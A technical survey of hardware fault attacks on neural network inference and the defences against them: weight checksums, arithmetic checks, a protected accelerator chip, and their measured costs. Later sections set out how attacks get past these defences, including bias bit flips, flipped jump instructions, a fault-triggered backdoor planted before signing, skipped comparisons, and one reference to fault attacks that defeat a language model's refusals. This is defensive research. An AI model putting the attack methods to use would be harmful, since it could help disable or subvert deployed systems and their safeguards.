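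Some experimental chips, called in-memory computing chips, use the same parts for storage and arithmetic. They store weights as the electrical resistance of memory cells. Applying the inputs to the cells produces currents that add up to the layer's sums, so a disturbed cell causes both a wrong weight and a wrong multiplication. Parrini, Soliman and colleagues designed two sets of checksums for such chips in *Error Detection and Correction Codes for Safe In-Memory Computations* (2024). The weights are spread over several blocks of cells. Extra columns in each block hold sums of that block's weights, and an extra block holds sums of matching columns across the other blocks.

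Together, the two sets of checksums show which block and which column are wrong, and the size of the mismatch gives the correction. The chip can correct errors in several columns of one block, or in one column of several blocks. If the errors are more widespread, it repeats the calculation. It also recalculates the checksums if the two sets give different totals for the error, since the checksum cells may be faulty.

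Parrini and colleagues simulated random errors in two types of cell, using networks with 4-bit weights. The table shows how much of its normal accuracy ResNet20 kept.

| Protection | Ferroelectric cells | Resistive cells |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 64% |
| Three copies and a majority vote | 15% | 85% |
| Checksums on the top two bits | 68% | 74% |
| Checksums on all four bits | 99% | 96% |

Full protection needs 112 to 225 per cent more cells, while the three-copy method needs 200 per cent more. The abstract reports less than half the area of the three-copy method and less than 40 per cent extra latency, but these figures are for checksums on three bits. The latency figure also applies only to ferroelectric cells. With resistive cells, the extra latency was up to 75 per cent. The tests did not include an attacker.

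### Duplicated neurons and activation statistics

Duplicating selected neurons along with their weights also covers both kinds of fault. In *Runtime Fault Injection Detection for FPGA-based DNN Execution Using Siamese Path Verification*, Feng, Ye and colleagues add the copies to the network as ordinary neurons, without retraining. If an original neuron and its copy give different outputs, either a weight has changed or the arithmetic has gone wrong in one of them. A wrong input goes undetected because both neurons receive it.

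The comparison also uses ordinary neurons. One subtracts the copy's output from the original's, and another does the reverse. The comparison needs both because ReLU turns negative values into zero. If the original gives 39 and the copy gives 359, the differences are −320 and 320, and ReLU keeps only the 320. Later layers pass any nonzero difference on to the network's output.

Feng and colleagues tested this design on a digit classifier. They simulated an attack that changed between 1 and 9 per cent of the weights, starting with the largest. Without protection, changing 7 per cent could reduce accuracy below 50 per cent. The defence duplicated the neurons with the most large weights, so it protected the weights that the attack targeted. An attacker who knew this could target the other neurons instead. Feng and colleagues suggest choosing different neurons at random each time the model is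 loaded, but they did not evaluate this.

The results are also hard to compare with those of other checks because they show the network's accuracy when a given share of its weights is assumed to be protected, and include no detection rate. Protecting 20 per cent of the weights in the first two layers and 60 per cent in the last took over 60 per cent less time than running a duplicate network. None of the tests injected faults into the arithmetic.

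The hardware counters in *BARE-AI*, published in October 2026, record statistics of each layer's outputs, such as the average, the spread and the share of values near zero. A classifier trained on normal and attacked runs is then used to detect whether the network has been altered. Because the statistics describe outputs, they could in principle reveal arithmetic faults as well as altered weights, but the tests changed only weights. A fault in a single neuron might also have little effect on the statistics of a whole layer.

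Unlike the other designs, *BARE-AI* was tested against adaptive attackers. It missed 5.1 per cent of their attacks on ResNet18 and 5.8 per cent on a vision transformer. It detected only 70 to 75 per cent of flips in the fraction bits of floating-point weights, but these flips do little damage.

False alarms are a more serious problem. In tests with one to eight random flips, the false-alarm rate was between 2.9 and 4.2 per cent, whereas an exact integer checksum raises no false alarms. If the rate in those tests applied to every inference, a device classifying ten images a second would raise a false alarm about every three seconds.

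The detection rates and the hardware overheads also come from different versions of the detector. The detection rates are for a combination of three machine-learning models running in software. The chip design instead uses a much smaller neural network trained to imitate them, and the paper does not report its accuracy separately. This design adds less than 4 per cent to the chip's area, about 3 per cent to its energy use and about 10 per cent to the inference time. The most useful statistics in the software version include the monitored network's loss. Calculating the loss normally requires the correct answer, which a deployed device does not have, and the paper does not explain how the device would calculate it.

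## What have combined defences achieved and cost in hardware?

The best evidence for combining the two kinds of protection comes from one chip that researchers at MIT and Northeastern University built and attacked. It detected every fault in their tests and needed 5.9 per cent more area and 37 per cent more energy than an unprotected version. However, it can detect a fault in the computation only if the attack also disturbs a sensor elsewhere on the chip.

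### The MIT and Northeastern chip

*An Energy-Efficient Neural Network Accelerator with Improved Protections Against Fault-Attacks* (Maji, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes an accelerator with 16 processing elements and 8-bit weights, made in a 28-nanometre process. Its example application is a smart card that recognises its owner's thumbprint. A card reader extracts features from the print and sends them to the card, where the accelerator reads the network from external DRAM and runs it. An attacker could corrupt the features or the weights on their way to the chip, or disturb the computation itself.

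The developer first protects the weights by replacing the lowest bit of each with a parity bit, chosen so that every byte has an even number of ones. For example, a weight of 4, or 00000100, becomes 00000101, which is 5. No weight changes by more than 1, and the team found almost no loss of accuracy. Parity alone would miss any two flips in the same byte, so the developer also encrypts the weights with Craft, a cipher designed for small circuits.

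Craft encrypts 64 bits at a time. The developer divides the weights into blocks of 64 and arranges each block in eight rows, with the top bits of all 64 weights in the first row, the next bits in the second, and so on. Craft then encrypts each row as a unit. When the chip reads a block, it decrypts the rows and checks the parity of every weight.

If an attacker changes one encrypted row, it decrypts to a different, random-looking row. About half of the 64 weights then have one wrong bit and fail the parity check. At least one weight must fail, because two different encrypted rows never decrypt to the same result.

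An attacker who changes several rows has a tiny chance of success. A weight passes if an even number of its bits have changed, which happens about half the time. All 64 weights therefore pass with a probability of about

(1/2)⁶⁴ = 2⁻⁶⁴ ≈ 5 × 10⁻²⁰

This matches the protection of a 64-bit authentication code for each block. Such a code would add 12.5 per cent to the storage, while the parity bits add only a little padding at the end of the data. The method would not work with counter-mode encryption, where an attacker could flip two chosen bits in the same weight without changing its parity.

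The encryption also depends on the memory address, so an attacker cannot move a valid block to another address. However, the attacker can still replay an old block encrypted with the same key.

### The cipher as a glitch sensor

While the network runs, the cipher keeps working and acts as a sensor. A small circuit tracks the parity of each 4-bit piece of the cipher's internal state and raises an alarm if the parity and the state don't match. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (2025), a survey that shares authors with the chip paper, gives a slightly different description, in which the cipher repeatedly encrypts and decrypts a value that should come out unchanged.

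The sensor works because a clock glitch reaches every circuit that shares the clock, and a broad electromagnetic pulse reaches many neighbouring circuits. An attack that corrupts the network's computation is therefore likely to corrupt the cipher too. The chip never checks the network's results, so it needs no separate tests for sums, biases, activation functions and the final choice of class. A checksum covers only some of these steps, but it can detect an error regardless of how the attacker caused it.

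### What the tests show

The team used an electromagnetic probe 4 mm in diameter. With the protections turned off, they searched for the position where the chip was most vulnerable. They then turned the protections on and recorded these results:

| Target | Attempts | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Network parameters, particularly biases | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Network inputs | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Computation | 100,000 | 100,000 |

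Focusing on biases is useful because a single fault in one can do far more damage than a fault in an ordinary weight. In a 2024 journal article, *An Energy-efficient Neural Network Accelerator With Improved Resilience Against Fault Attacks*, the team extended the work to clock glitches. According to the survey, the chip detected all 3 million of them.

A perfect score in a finite test does not mean that the miss rate is zero. If the chip misses each attack independently with probability *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

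*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 100,000 attempts, the bound is about 3 in 100,000. For the 3 million clock glitches, it is about 1 in a million.

These bounds apply only to attacks like those in the tests, on the same chip and with similar equipment and settings. The encryption gives a much stronger guarantee against altered weights, which holds however the attacker changes the data. The test results are the main evidence on faults in the computation.

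At a miss rate of 3 in 100,000, an attacker making a thousand attempts a minute would succeed after about 33 minutes on average. The chip can repeat an operation after an error and alert the user if errors continue. If the system stopped after ten alarms, the attacker's chance of success would be at most about 3 in 10,000.

### Faults that miss the sensor

A narrowly aimed fault would probably go unnoticed. The survey acknowledges that the sensor cannot detect such a fault if it leaves the detection circuit undisturbed. For example, a laser might change a sum in one processing element after the weights have passed their parity check. The cipher would still work correctly, and the chip would not check the sum. A change to a decrypted weight inside the chip could also go undetected.

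Maji and colleagues excluded laser attacks from their tests because the attacker has to open the chip's package. Their 100 per cent detection rate therefore does not apply to the most precise attacks on microcontrollers described earlier.

Spreading sensors across the chip would make a fault harder to hide. *Design-Agnostic Distributed Timing Fault Injection Monitor with End-to-End Design Automation* (2025) describes a small circuit that compares every tick of the chip's clock with its own copy. It also detects changes in the delay of nearby logic. The prototype worked at clock speeds from 2 MHz to 1.26 GHz. Because the circuit monitors timing, it might miss a laser attack that flips a stored bit without delaying a signal.

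### The chip's costs

The abstract gives only the 5.9 per cent increase in area. Energy use rises by about 37 per cent, from 1.37 to 1.88 picojoules per multiply-and-add step at the chip's lowest voltage. The ten-class image network from the first section needs about 12 million of these steps, so the protection would raise its energy per image from about 17 to 23 microjoules, not counting external memory. Maji and colleagues do not report how much longer an inference takes.

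For comparison, they list several chips that protect the AES cipher against faults. Duplicating the main circuit added 104 per cent to the area of one chip, a combination of arithmetic and parity checks added 40 per cent to another, and laser sensors added 28 per cent to a third. The accelerator's area overhead is lower partly because its cipher both protects the weights and monitors the computation.

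### Later designs

No later system appears to have combined both layers and undergone a physical attack. The closest designs lack one layer, a physical test or both:

- *SANAI* checks stored weights with a circuit that its developers tested in simulation. The accelerator runs at about 33 MHz with or without the checker, so the absence of added delay may not hold for a faster design.
- *BARE-AI* monitors the outputs of each layer, but its tests changed only weights. A setting that reduces the extra inference time from about 10 to 6 per cent is available.
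- *SeDA* encrypts and checks external memory. Its performance figures come from simulators, and it does not check the arithmetic.
- Ordoñez and Yang (2024), in *Enhancing DNN Accelerator Integrity via Selective and Permuted Recomputation*, repeat selected computations in a changed order to resist clock glitches. This restored 90 to 95 per cent of the original accuracy and added less than 1.61 per cent to the running time. Repetition does not reveal an altered weight in memory.

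*FATCAT* (2026), a paper on fault attacks that target a language model's refusals, recommends checking weights in memory, duplicating important operations and adding physical sensors. It warns that checking every weight during each inference would cause noticeable delay, and suggests checking only the most important layers or checking periodically.

An earlier proposal, *Deterministic and Statistical Strategies to Protect ANNs against Fault Injection Attacks* (Köylü, Reinbrecht and colleagues, 2021), combines two software checks. It runs a known image through the network and compares all 1,000 output values with stored ones. This is more sensitive than comparing only the chosen class, because a fault may change the scores without changing which class scores highest. In simulations on three image classifiers, this comparison detected 64 to 84 per cent of single faults in the parameters, including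 almost all that caused a wrong answer. It raised no false alarms, but running it with every inference doubled the time.

The second check measures the share of neurons in each layer with a positive output and raises an alarm if this share is unusual. It added less than 2 per cent to the running time, but gave false alarms for 1.6 to 3.8 per cent of images at its best settings. Köylü and colleagues report that it detected at least 96 per cent of the faults that affected the network's answer, but their formula counts every undetected harmless fault as a success.

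The detection rate is lower in the paper's own figures. Ten faults in AlexNet caused wrong answers in 14 per cent of tests. The check missed 22 per cent of these harmful cases, or 3.1 per cent of all tests. Across the three networks, it detected about 53 to 90 per cent of harmful single faults.

Köylü and colleagues suggest running the statistical check continuously and the known image either at intervals or only after an alarm. Running the known image only after an alarm would remove false alarms, but it would also dismiss any real fault that disappeared before the image ran. They did not test either combination.

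### Full duplication

Duplication is a useful baseline because it can cover every step of the computation and needs no mathematical relation. Running the network twice on a microcontroller roughly doubles the time and energy. *Safe-NEureka* (2026) reports similar increases for a satellite accelerator that can switch between a fast mode and a redundant one. Compared with an unprotected design, the redundant mode reduced throughput by 48 per cent and energy efficiency by 53 per cent, so the same work took about 1.9 times as long and used about 2.1 times as much energy. The fast mode reduced throughput by 5 per cent.

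Duplication still needs a separate copy of the weights or another form of weight protection, because both runs would otherwise read the same altered weight. An attacker may also be able to repeat the same fault in both runs.

### DeepDyve's smaller network

*DeepDyve* reduces the overhead of duplication by using a much smaller second network. If both networks predict the same class, the device accepts it. Otherwise, the device reruns the main network and accepts the new prediction, even if it differs from the small network's.

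The extra computation comes from running the small checking network and repeating the computation for images on which it disagrees with the main network. On CIFAR-10, the small network needed 0.8 per cent of the main network's computation, and the two disagreed on 8.4 per cent of images even without faults, so the total overhead was 9.2 per cent. A larger checker would disagree less often but need more computation. Grouping easily confused classes, such as cats and dogs, can also reduce repeats, but the checker then misses faults that turn one of those classes into the other.

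The table gives results from simulations in which all wrong answers counted equally. The percentages in the last two columns refer only to faults that changed the answer.

| Dataset | Extra computation | Random faults detected | Chosen bit flips detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.1% | 75.9% | 97.9% |
| German traffic signs | 2.6% | 94.9% | 99.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.4% | 80.8% | 99.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36.8% | 83.0% | 99.98% |

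The figures in DeepDyve's abstract, 90 per cent less risk for about 10 per cent more computation, do not apply to all four datasets. On CIFAR-100, DeepDyve came close to them only when the test excluded errors in the 75 per cent of classes that the main network recognised least reliably.

Even so, DeepDyve compares well with some other methods. The paper cites an earlier scheme that duplicated selected neurons and needed 40 per cent more computation to detect 60 per cent of faults on CIFAR-10. A limit on the size of each layer's outputs detected only 3 to 13 per cent of the harmful random faults in the DeepDyve tests, because most faulty values stayed within the normal range.

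Detecting a bit flip in a stored weight does not repair the weight. DeepDyve assumes that a fault will be gone by the second run, partly because a Rowhammer attack takes minutes to prepare. But the altered weight stays in memory, so the attacker does not need to repeat the attack. The second run would produce the same wrong answer, and the device would accept it. Reloading the weights before the second run would fix this if the device had a clean copy.

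The savings may also be smaller on a microcontroller. The main network for CIFAR-10 was a ResNet-152 with 58 million parameters, far more than the task requires. A network small enough for a microcontroller has fewer unnecessary parameters to remove, so an even smaller checker would probably produce a different result more often.

### A budget for a microcontroller

The following example estimates the overhead of both defences for a network with 250 kB of 8-bit weights on a 200 MHz processor. An unprotected inference takes 200 milliseconds, or 40 million cycles, which is enough for about 50 million operations at the speed of the ten-class image network.

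The time needed to check the weights depends on the number of cycles per byte. None of the schemes described so far comes with a measured rate for a microcontroller, so the table assumes round figures of 1 cycle per byte for a plain sum, 10 for a cyclic redundancy check (CRC) and 50 for a keyed cryptographic code. The last three columns show the average increase in time per inference.

| Weight check | Time per scan | Every inference | Every 10 inferences | Every 100 inferences |
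|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1.25 ms | 0.6% | 0.06% | 0.006% |
| CRC | 12.5 ms | 6.3% | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| Keyed code | 62.5 ms | 31% | 3.1% | 0.3% |

With a scan before every tenth inference, an altered weight can affect up to ten answers, or about two seconds of operation.

The averages also don't show that a full scan with the keyed code adds 62.5 milliseconds to every tenth inference. That delay may be too long for a camera or motor controller. The device could instead check a different tenth of the weights before each inference, which would add 6.25 milliseconds to each one and still cover every weight once in ten inferences. This would need ten 64-bit codes, which take up 80 bytes in total.

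Suppose that every layer has 32 filters and uses the extra-filter check on its arithmetic. Two extra 8-bit filters per layer increase the number of multiplications by 6.25 per cent, which adds 12.5 milliseconds. If the network has 100,000 outputs and adding each one to a checksum takes two cycles, the added time rises to 13.5 milliseconds. The stored filter sums take up about 16 kB.

If a simple ReLU or table check takes five cycles, checking 100,000 activation function outputs adds 2.5 milliseconds. The next table combines the three overheads.

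| Protection | Weights | Arithmetic | Activations | Total inference time | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum every inference | 1.25 ms | 13.5 ms | 2.5 ms | 217 ms | 9% |
| Keyed code, a tenth of the weights each time | 6.25 ms | 13.5 ms | 2.5 ms | 222 ms | 11% |
| Keyed code every inference | 62.5 ms | 13.5 ms | 2.5 ms | 279 ms | 39% |
| Two complete runs, no weight check | None | Included | Included | 400 ms | 100% |

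The second option looks like a reasonable compromise. Filter sums computed before deployment can detect many altered weights during the inference that uses those weights, and the keyed code would later detect changes that cancel out in the sums. The lowest-overhead option is much weaker against an attacker, because a plain sum of the weights and the filter sums can both miss the same carefully chosen changes.

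The result depends strongly on how often the network reuses its weights. A fully connected network uses each weight only once per inference, so with 250 kB of weights it would need about 500,000 operations, which take 2 milliseconds at the same speed. A scan with the keyed code would still take 62.5 milliseconds, about 31 times as long. A developer would therefore need to time both the inference and the check on the intended chip, including any delay in reading flash memory.

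### Why the published percentages cannot be added

An overhead percentage depends on what the researchers measured and what they compared it with. A GPU may run a check on arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle. An FPGA or custom chip can run it on a separate circuit, which adds area but may not add time. A microcontroller with one processor usually has to run the check before or after the normal work, so nearly all the extra cycles add to the running time.

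The overhead of MAED's sigmoid check, for example, is only 0.13 per cent because the baseline is very slow. If the check's 13,120 extra cycles are for one evaluation, 100,000 evaluations would add 1.3 billion cycles, 33 times as many as the whole inference takes in the example above.

The amount of hardware a check needs can also vary widely with its design, even on the same device. Köylü and colleagues designed their statistical check for an FPGA in two ways. Using an ordinary adder increased the accelerator's logic by 32.5 per cent, while using stored tables increased it by 0.46 per cent but required 290 kilobits of memory.

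If two checks share a circuit, as they do on the MIT and Northeastern chip, their combined overhead can be less than the sum of their separate overheads. It can also be more if both need the same memory connection at the same time, so the only way to determine it is to measure the complete system.

### The cost of stopping or repeating

The budget above covers only inferences that raise no alarm. If the device in the second option detects an error at the end of an inference and starts again, the answer takes about 444 milliseconds instead of 222. A device with a 300-millisecond deadline would have time to run the checks but not to repeat the inference.

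Checking each layer as it finishes reduces the delay, because the device can repeat just that layer if it fails. The MIT and Northeastern chip stops sooner. In one demonstration, it detected a fault while computing the first neuron and did not start the second.

To recover from an altered weight, the device also needs a clean copy, which would take up another 250 kB in the example. If it keeps that copy in the same flash memory, it has to check the copy before using it.

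False alarms also cause repeats. At the rates Köylü and colleagues measured for their statistical check, a device handling five images a second would have a false alarm every 5 to 13 seconds. The repeats would add little computation on average, but each would delay an answer.

An attacker can also trigger alarms deliberately. If the device repeats the computation after every alarm, the attacker gets more chances to cause an undetected fault and can prevent the device from ever answering. Stopping after a few alarms reduces those chances but makes the device easier to shut down. A thumbprint lock can usually refuse entry safely. A self-driving car cannot simply stop processing camera images, so Köylü and colleagues suggest warning the driver that automated driving is about to disengage. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* notes that systems that must work without interruption may need to correct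 errors as well as detect them.

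## Which attacks get past both layers?

An attacker who knows both defences can target whatever neither one protects. Some recent attacks change parameters that weight signatures do not cover, and others change the program that runs the network. One attack triggers a backdoor that was already in the weights when the developer signed them. An attacker may also be able to skip a check with a second fault, learn secrets from its alarms, or use them to shut the device down.

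### Biases and other 32-bit values

Many weight defences protect only the 8-bit weights, which leaves the small 32-bit tensors exposed. Abumandour and colleagues' CoarseHammer attack exploits this weakness by flipping bits in the biases of image and speech networks, or in the normalisation values that language models use to rescale the numbers passing between layers. The attacker has to know the network's structure but not its weights, and needs no sample inputs, because a flip anywhere in these tensors is useful to the attacker.

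The team first simulated the attack, assuming that every chosen bit flipped. The six image and speech networks had between 22,600 and 23.5 million parameters, so some were small enough for a microcontroller. With up to 32 random flips in the 32-bit tensors, each network's accuracy fell to the level of random guessing in at least 89.8 per cent of runs. ResNet50 was the most resistant, and successful runs against it took a median of 14 flips. When the team spread 64 random flips over all the parameters, the median accuracy of most networks hardly changed.

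Ranger, a defence that clips each layer's outputs to the largest value seen on sample data, did not change CoarseHammer's success rate on any of the six networks, because 8-bit inference already clips values to nearly the same range. A flipped high bit in a bias pushes a whole channel to the end of that range, which is still an allowed value. Stricter limits for each channel lowered the success rate on ResNet50 from 89.8 to 66.5 per cent, but the rate stayed above 96 per cent on the other five networks.

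*Aegis* (2023) adds small classifiers at several depths of the network and takes each answer from a randomly chosen one, so a fault in a late layer cannot affect answers that exit earlier. According to Abumandour and colleagues, the progressive bit search can then need up to 38 times as many flips. On ResNet18, however, *Aegis* raised CoarseHammer's median only from four flips to six. Most of CoarseHammer's targets are in the first few layers, which feed at least eight of the nine exits. Training the added classifiers against CoarseHammer's own flips raised the median to ten, but the attack still succeeded in 99 per cent of runs.

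Abumandour and colleagues argue that existing weight signatures would not stop the attack either, because RADAR protects the high bits of 8-bit weights and HASHTAG covers only selected layers. They did not test any signature scheme. Their argument depends on this partial coverage, and a keyed code over every stored parameter would detect a flipped bias like any other change. In the six networks, the 32-bit tensors hold between 0.2 and 9.7 per cent of the parameter bits, so including them would lengthen a scan by at most about 11 per cent. In the smallest network, they amount to roughly 590 values, or 2.4 KB.

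An arithmetic checksum that covers the biases can also detect the flip, but MAED cannot. Neither the checksum nor MAED covers the scale factors. Abumandour and colleagues cite a study by Gongye and Fei which found that one bit flip in a scale factor could disable a quantised network on an FPGA. In a device with checks like those described so far, only the memory check could catch this flip.

CoarseHammer also worked on a real Intel server, where it took 24 to 32 seconds and brought the median accuracy of all ten models to within 2.2 percentage points of random guessing. It needs the parameters to be in DRAM, which rules out many microcontrollers. But Gaine and colleagues caused faults in biases on a Cortex-M4, which suggests that physical attacks can exploit the same weakness.

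Choosing memory with fewer weak cells protects less against CoarseHammer than against earlier attacks. In simulated memory where one cell in 100 million could flip, CoarseHammer succeeded in up to 84 per cent of runs, while three attacks that look for particular weight bits never succeeded.

### Faults in the program

A weight check does not cover the program's instructions, so an attacker can evade it by changing an instruction and leaving every parameter intact. *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack called FrameFlip on OpenBLAS, a library of matrix routines that several machine-learning frameworks share. One flipped bit reverses the condition of a jump, for example from "if equal" to "if not equal". The routine then takes the wrong path for every network that uses it.

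The attacker does not need to know anything about the network. In tests on ten combinations of network and dataset, one bit flip reduced accuracy to about chance or below. ResNet50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76 per cent to zero. The attack applies to networks that run on a CPU and load the library from DRAM, and the team did not test it on GPUs.

Block-level control-flow integrity would probably miss this fault. Both paths from a conditional jump are legal, so the signatures match whichever one the program takes.

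An arithmetic checksum should do better, but only if separate code computes the prediction. If the extra filter runs in the same routine as the others and a fault makes that routine stop too early, the extra filter's output has the same error. The table uses the earlier example, with weights [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and inputs 5 and 6.

| Fault in the matrix routine | Outputs | Sum of outputs | Extra filter in the same routine | Prediction from separate code |
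|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17, 39 | 56 | 56, pass | 56, pass |
| Stops after the first input | 5, 15 | 20 | 20, pass | 56, error |
| Returns before computing anything | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, pass | 56, error |

Li and colleagues tested *DeepDyve*, which compares the main network with a smaller one, but did not test checksums. The flipped bit corrupted both networks because both used the same library. On a traffic-sign classifier, DeepDyve flagged almost every prediction as faulty, with a false-positive rate of 99.42 per cent, which the team counts as a failure. The constant disagreement between the networks would reveal that something was wrong, but DeepDyve responds to a disagreement by rerunning the main network and accepting its answer, which would be wrong again.

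Compiled networks have a similar weakness. A deep-learning compiler, such as TVM, turns a network into a self-contained program whose instructions encode the network's structure. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examined 16 such programs and found an average of 16,599 vulnerable bits in each. The Rowhammer attacks in the study needed an average of 1.4 bit flips to reduce accuracy to the level of random guessing, and 71 per cent needed only one.

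The attacker has to know the network's structure but not its weights, because many of the same bits are vulnerable in any program with that structure. Quantisation gave little protection because an 8-bit format limits how far a flip can move a weight, but not what a changed instruction can do.

A developer can close much of this gap by extending the weight signature to cover the program and its libraries. This adds little data for a compiled network. One compiled ResNet50, for example, has about 43 KB of instructions and more than 20 million parameters. But the signature cannot detect a glitch that skips an instruction once, because the stored program is still correct.

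Even a check aimed at the right step can miss such a skip. Hommes and colleagues describe a proposed test for softmax that checks whether the output probabilities add up to one. The glitches mentioned earlier cut the softmax loop short, leaving the first class with a probability of 1 and the others at 0, so the output would pass this test. Counting the loop's iterations would catch the early exit.

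### BitShield

If the check is part of the program, an attacker can change it too. *BITSHIELD* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one flipped bit makes a function return before it reaches a checksum comparison. The paper's defence for compiled networks, BitShield, makes the code checksum part of a calculation, so an attacker can't get past it just by skipping the comparison.

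BitShield first measures whether the network is behaving normally. It compares the output probabilities *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ with a uniform guess of 1/*n* for each class, and calculates how the last layer's weights would have to change to move the output towards that guess. For a last layer followed by softmax, the total size of this gradient works out as

score = (Σ |*y*ᵢ − 1/*n*|) × (Σ |*h*ⱼ|)

where the *h*ⱼ are the inputs to the last layer. The developer records the smallest, average and largest scores on the training data. The permitted range extends beyond the smallest and largest scores by 30 per cent of their distances from the average. If these scores are 2, 4 and 10, for example, the range runs from 1.4 to 11.8. A layer that returns only zeros gives every class the same probability, so its score is zero and BitShield raises an alarm.

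The compiler then hides some of the numbers in this calculation by XORing them with the correct checksum of the program. At runtime, the device recomputes the checksum and uses it to recover them. If a number is 0110 and the checksum is 1010, the program stores 1100, and 1100 XOR 1010 gives 0110. If a changed instruction turns the checksum into 1011, the result is 0111 and the score comes out wrong. BitShield also compares the checksum with the correct value before each layer and deliberately crashes the program if they differ, but skipping that comparison doesn't stop a changed checksum from making the score wrong.

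Chen and colleagues tested BitShield against simulated attackers who knew its design. None of 5,000 attacks on the code succeeded, but in 2,346 of them the attacker found no usable bit to flip. Of 2,500 attacks on the weights, 187 (7.5 per cent) succeeded. The rate rose to about 15 per cent when the attacker could avoid up to 90 per cent of the bits that most affect the score. BitShield increased running time by 2.5 per cent on average and raised no false alarms on test images at its normal setting.

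These results come from floating-point networks on a server, with simulated Rowhammer. Three weaknesses would matter more on a microcontroller:

- The score depends on how confident the output is, not on which class wins. Swapping the probabilities of two classes leaves it unchanged.
- A skipped instruction does not change the program's checksum, so only the score could reveal it.
- The checksum, Adler-32, consists of a plain sum and a position-weighted sum, so it has the same blind spot as that pair of sums in an arithmetic check. Rowhammer could rarely produce such a pattern, but an attacker who can write to the program's memory could.

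### A fault that triggers a backdoor

A signature proves only that the weights have not changed since someone signed them. In LATCH, an attack that Hommes and colleagues tested on a Cortex-M4, the attacker plants a backdoor in the weights during training or distribution, before the developer signs them. The developer then computes the signature from the altered weights, so every later check passes.

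A hardware fault triggers the LATCH backdoor, whereas most backdoors respond to a pattern in the input, such as a mark on an image. The attacker first uses an identical board to find a fault that reliably sets one intermediate value to a known number, such as 127, the highest value in an 8-bit format. The attacker then trains the network to choose a particular class whenever that value appears in that position. In another version, the attacker edits the trained weights by hand so that a 127 in that position passes through a chain of large weights to the chosen class.

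Without a fault, the poisoned digit classifiers with a backdoor in the second convolution layer were 99.4 per cent accurate, or 97.4 per cent with hand-edited weights. Electromagnetic pulses aimed at that layer produced the value that triggers the backdoor in 17.8 per cent of attempts, and voltage glitches produced it in every attempt. Whenever the value appeared, the network chose the attacker's class. The same fault did not affect the accuracy of a clean network. Of four standard backdoor detectors, one found the backdoor in this layer of the digit classifier, and none found it in a classifier for small colour images.

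Detecting the fault itself is the only remaining way to stop the attack at runtime. Hommes and colleagues did not test LATCH against checksums or MAED, but how these checks work shows which faults they should catch. The middle column assumes the version of the single-total check that sums a layer's inputs as the previous layer produces them.

| Where the value becomes 127 | Extra-filter check | Single-total check | MAED |
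|---|---|---|---|
| In the layer's sum | Detects | Detects | Misses |
| During rescaling or ReLU | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| In memory, before the next layer reads it | Misses | Detects | Misses |
| In the input image, as the device copies it | Misses | Misses | Misses |

The team's most precise attack hit the multiply-and-add instruction, which puts it in the first row, so an integer checksum should detect it even though only one value in the layer changes. MAED misses the ReLU fault because it tests only for a forced zero. The stricter test described earlier, ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*) = *x*, would catch it.

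Hommes and colleagues also built a defence for the copying step. The device reads each byte twice, adds a different random number to each copy, subtracts it again and compares the results. It then writes the byte to its destination and reads it back. In 500 attempts with electromagnetic pulses, the defence raised an alarm 107 times and no fault got through. By the rule used for the MIT and Northeastern chip, this result shows only that the miss rate is probably below about 0.6 per cent.

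A similar defence for the multiply-and-add instruction relies on the identity

(*a* + *r*)*b* + *c* − *rb* = *ab* + *c*

where *r* is random. The device evaluates the left side with two different values of *r* and compares the results. This takes ten instructions instead of one, so it would make inference roughly ten times slower. The extra-filter check would cover the same fault with two extra 8-bit filters, because the filter sums do not fit into one. In a layer with 32 filters, those two add about 6 per cent to the multiplications.

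A smaller second network, as in *DeepDyve*, might also work well here. If the developer trained it independently, it would not contain the backdoor and would usually output a different class from the attacker's. The device would then rerun the main network, and the fault would be gone by then unless the attacker repeated it. The protection fails if the second network was trained on the same poisoned data.

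LATCH requires access to both the supply chain and the device. In the experiments, the program also sent a signal to help time the fault, which a real product would not do. Hommes and colleagues suggest that an attacker could instead time the fault using the device's electrical activity, but they left this for future work.

### Skipping the comparison

Most checks in both layers end in a comparison and a jump to an alarm routine. If one fault corrupts the network and a second skips the comparison, the device accepts the wrong result. Hommes and colleagues simulated this attack on their own defence for the multiply-and-add instruction and found eight pairs of instructions that an attacker could skip to defeat it.

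The researchers could not carry out a double attack on the chip. Defeating their copying defence would take two pulses within 400 nanoseconds, but their equipment needed at least 800 nanoseconds to recover its strength between pulses. They note that another commercial pulse generator allows a gap of only 10 nanoseconds, so the design of the defence does not itself prevent the attack.

Programs that handle cryptographic keys have the same problem, and a common defence is to repeat the comparison. Suppose a glitch skips a comparison 20 per cent of the time, skips are independent, and the device shuts down after ten alarms. The table shows the chance that an attacker who can already corrupt the network gets at least one wrong answer accepted before the shutdown.

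| Comparisons to skip | Chance of skipping all of them | Chance of success before the tenth alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 89% |
| 2 | 4% | 34% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 0.3% |

Repeating a comparison improves protection and adds only a few instructions. But the skips are independent only if the comparisons are far enough apart, because one long glitch might skip two neighbouring ones. A fault in their shared input would also defeat them all. Random delays between the comparisons make the second and later glitches harder to time.

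The alarm counter needs protection too, since an attacker could make the processor skip the instruction that increases it. A device can avoid this by recording a failure before each check and erasing the record only if the check passes. Every check then writes to flash memory, which wears out with repeated writing, so this method suits a lock that runs occasionally better than a camera that runs all day.

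Another reply removes the comparison and makes an error spoil the result. If *S* is the actual checksum and *P* the predicted one, the device can output

*y* + *r*(*S* − *P*)

where *r* is a random number. When the two checksums agree, the second term is zero and the output is correct. When they differ, the output is random. This works well for encryption, where the aim is to stop a faulty result from revealing the key. It is less useful for a classifier, because an attacker who wants any wrong answer may be satisfied with a random one.

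A lock could solve this problem by making the command to open depend on the authentication code of its weights. It could store a 64-bit command XORed with the correct code, then recover the command by XORing the stored value with the code it computes at runtime. If the weights have changed, the result is not a valid command and the lock stays shut. Skipping the calculation does not help the attacker, because the stored value alone is not a valid command either.

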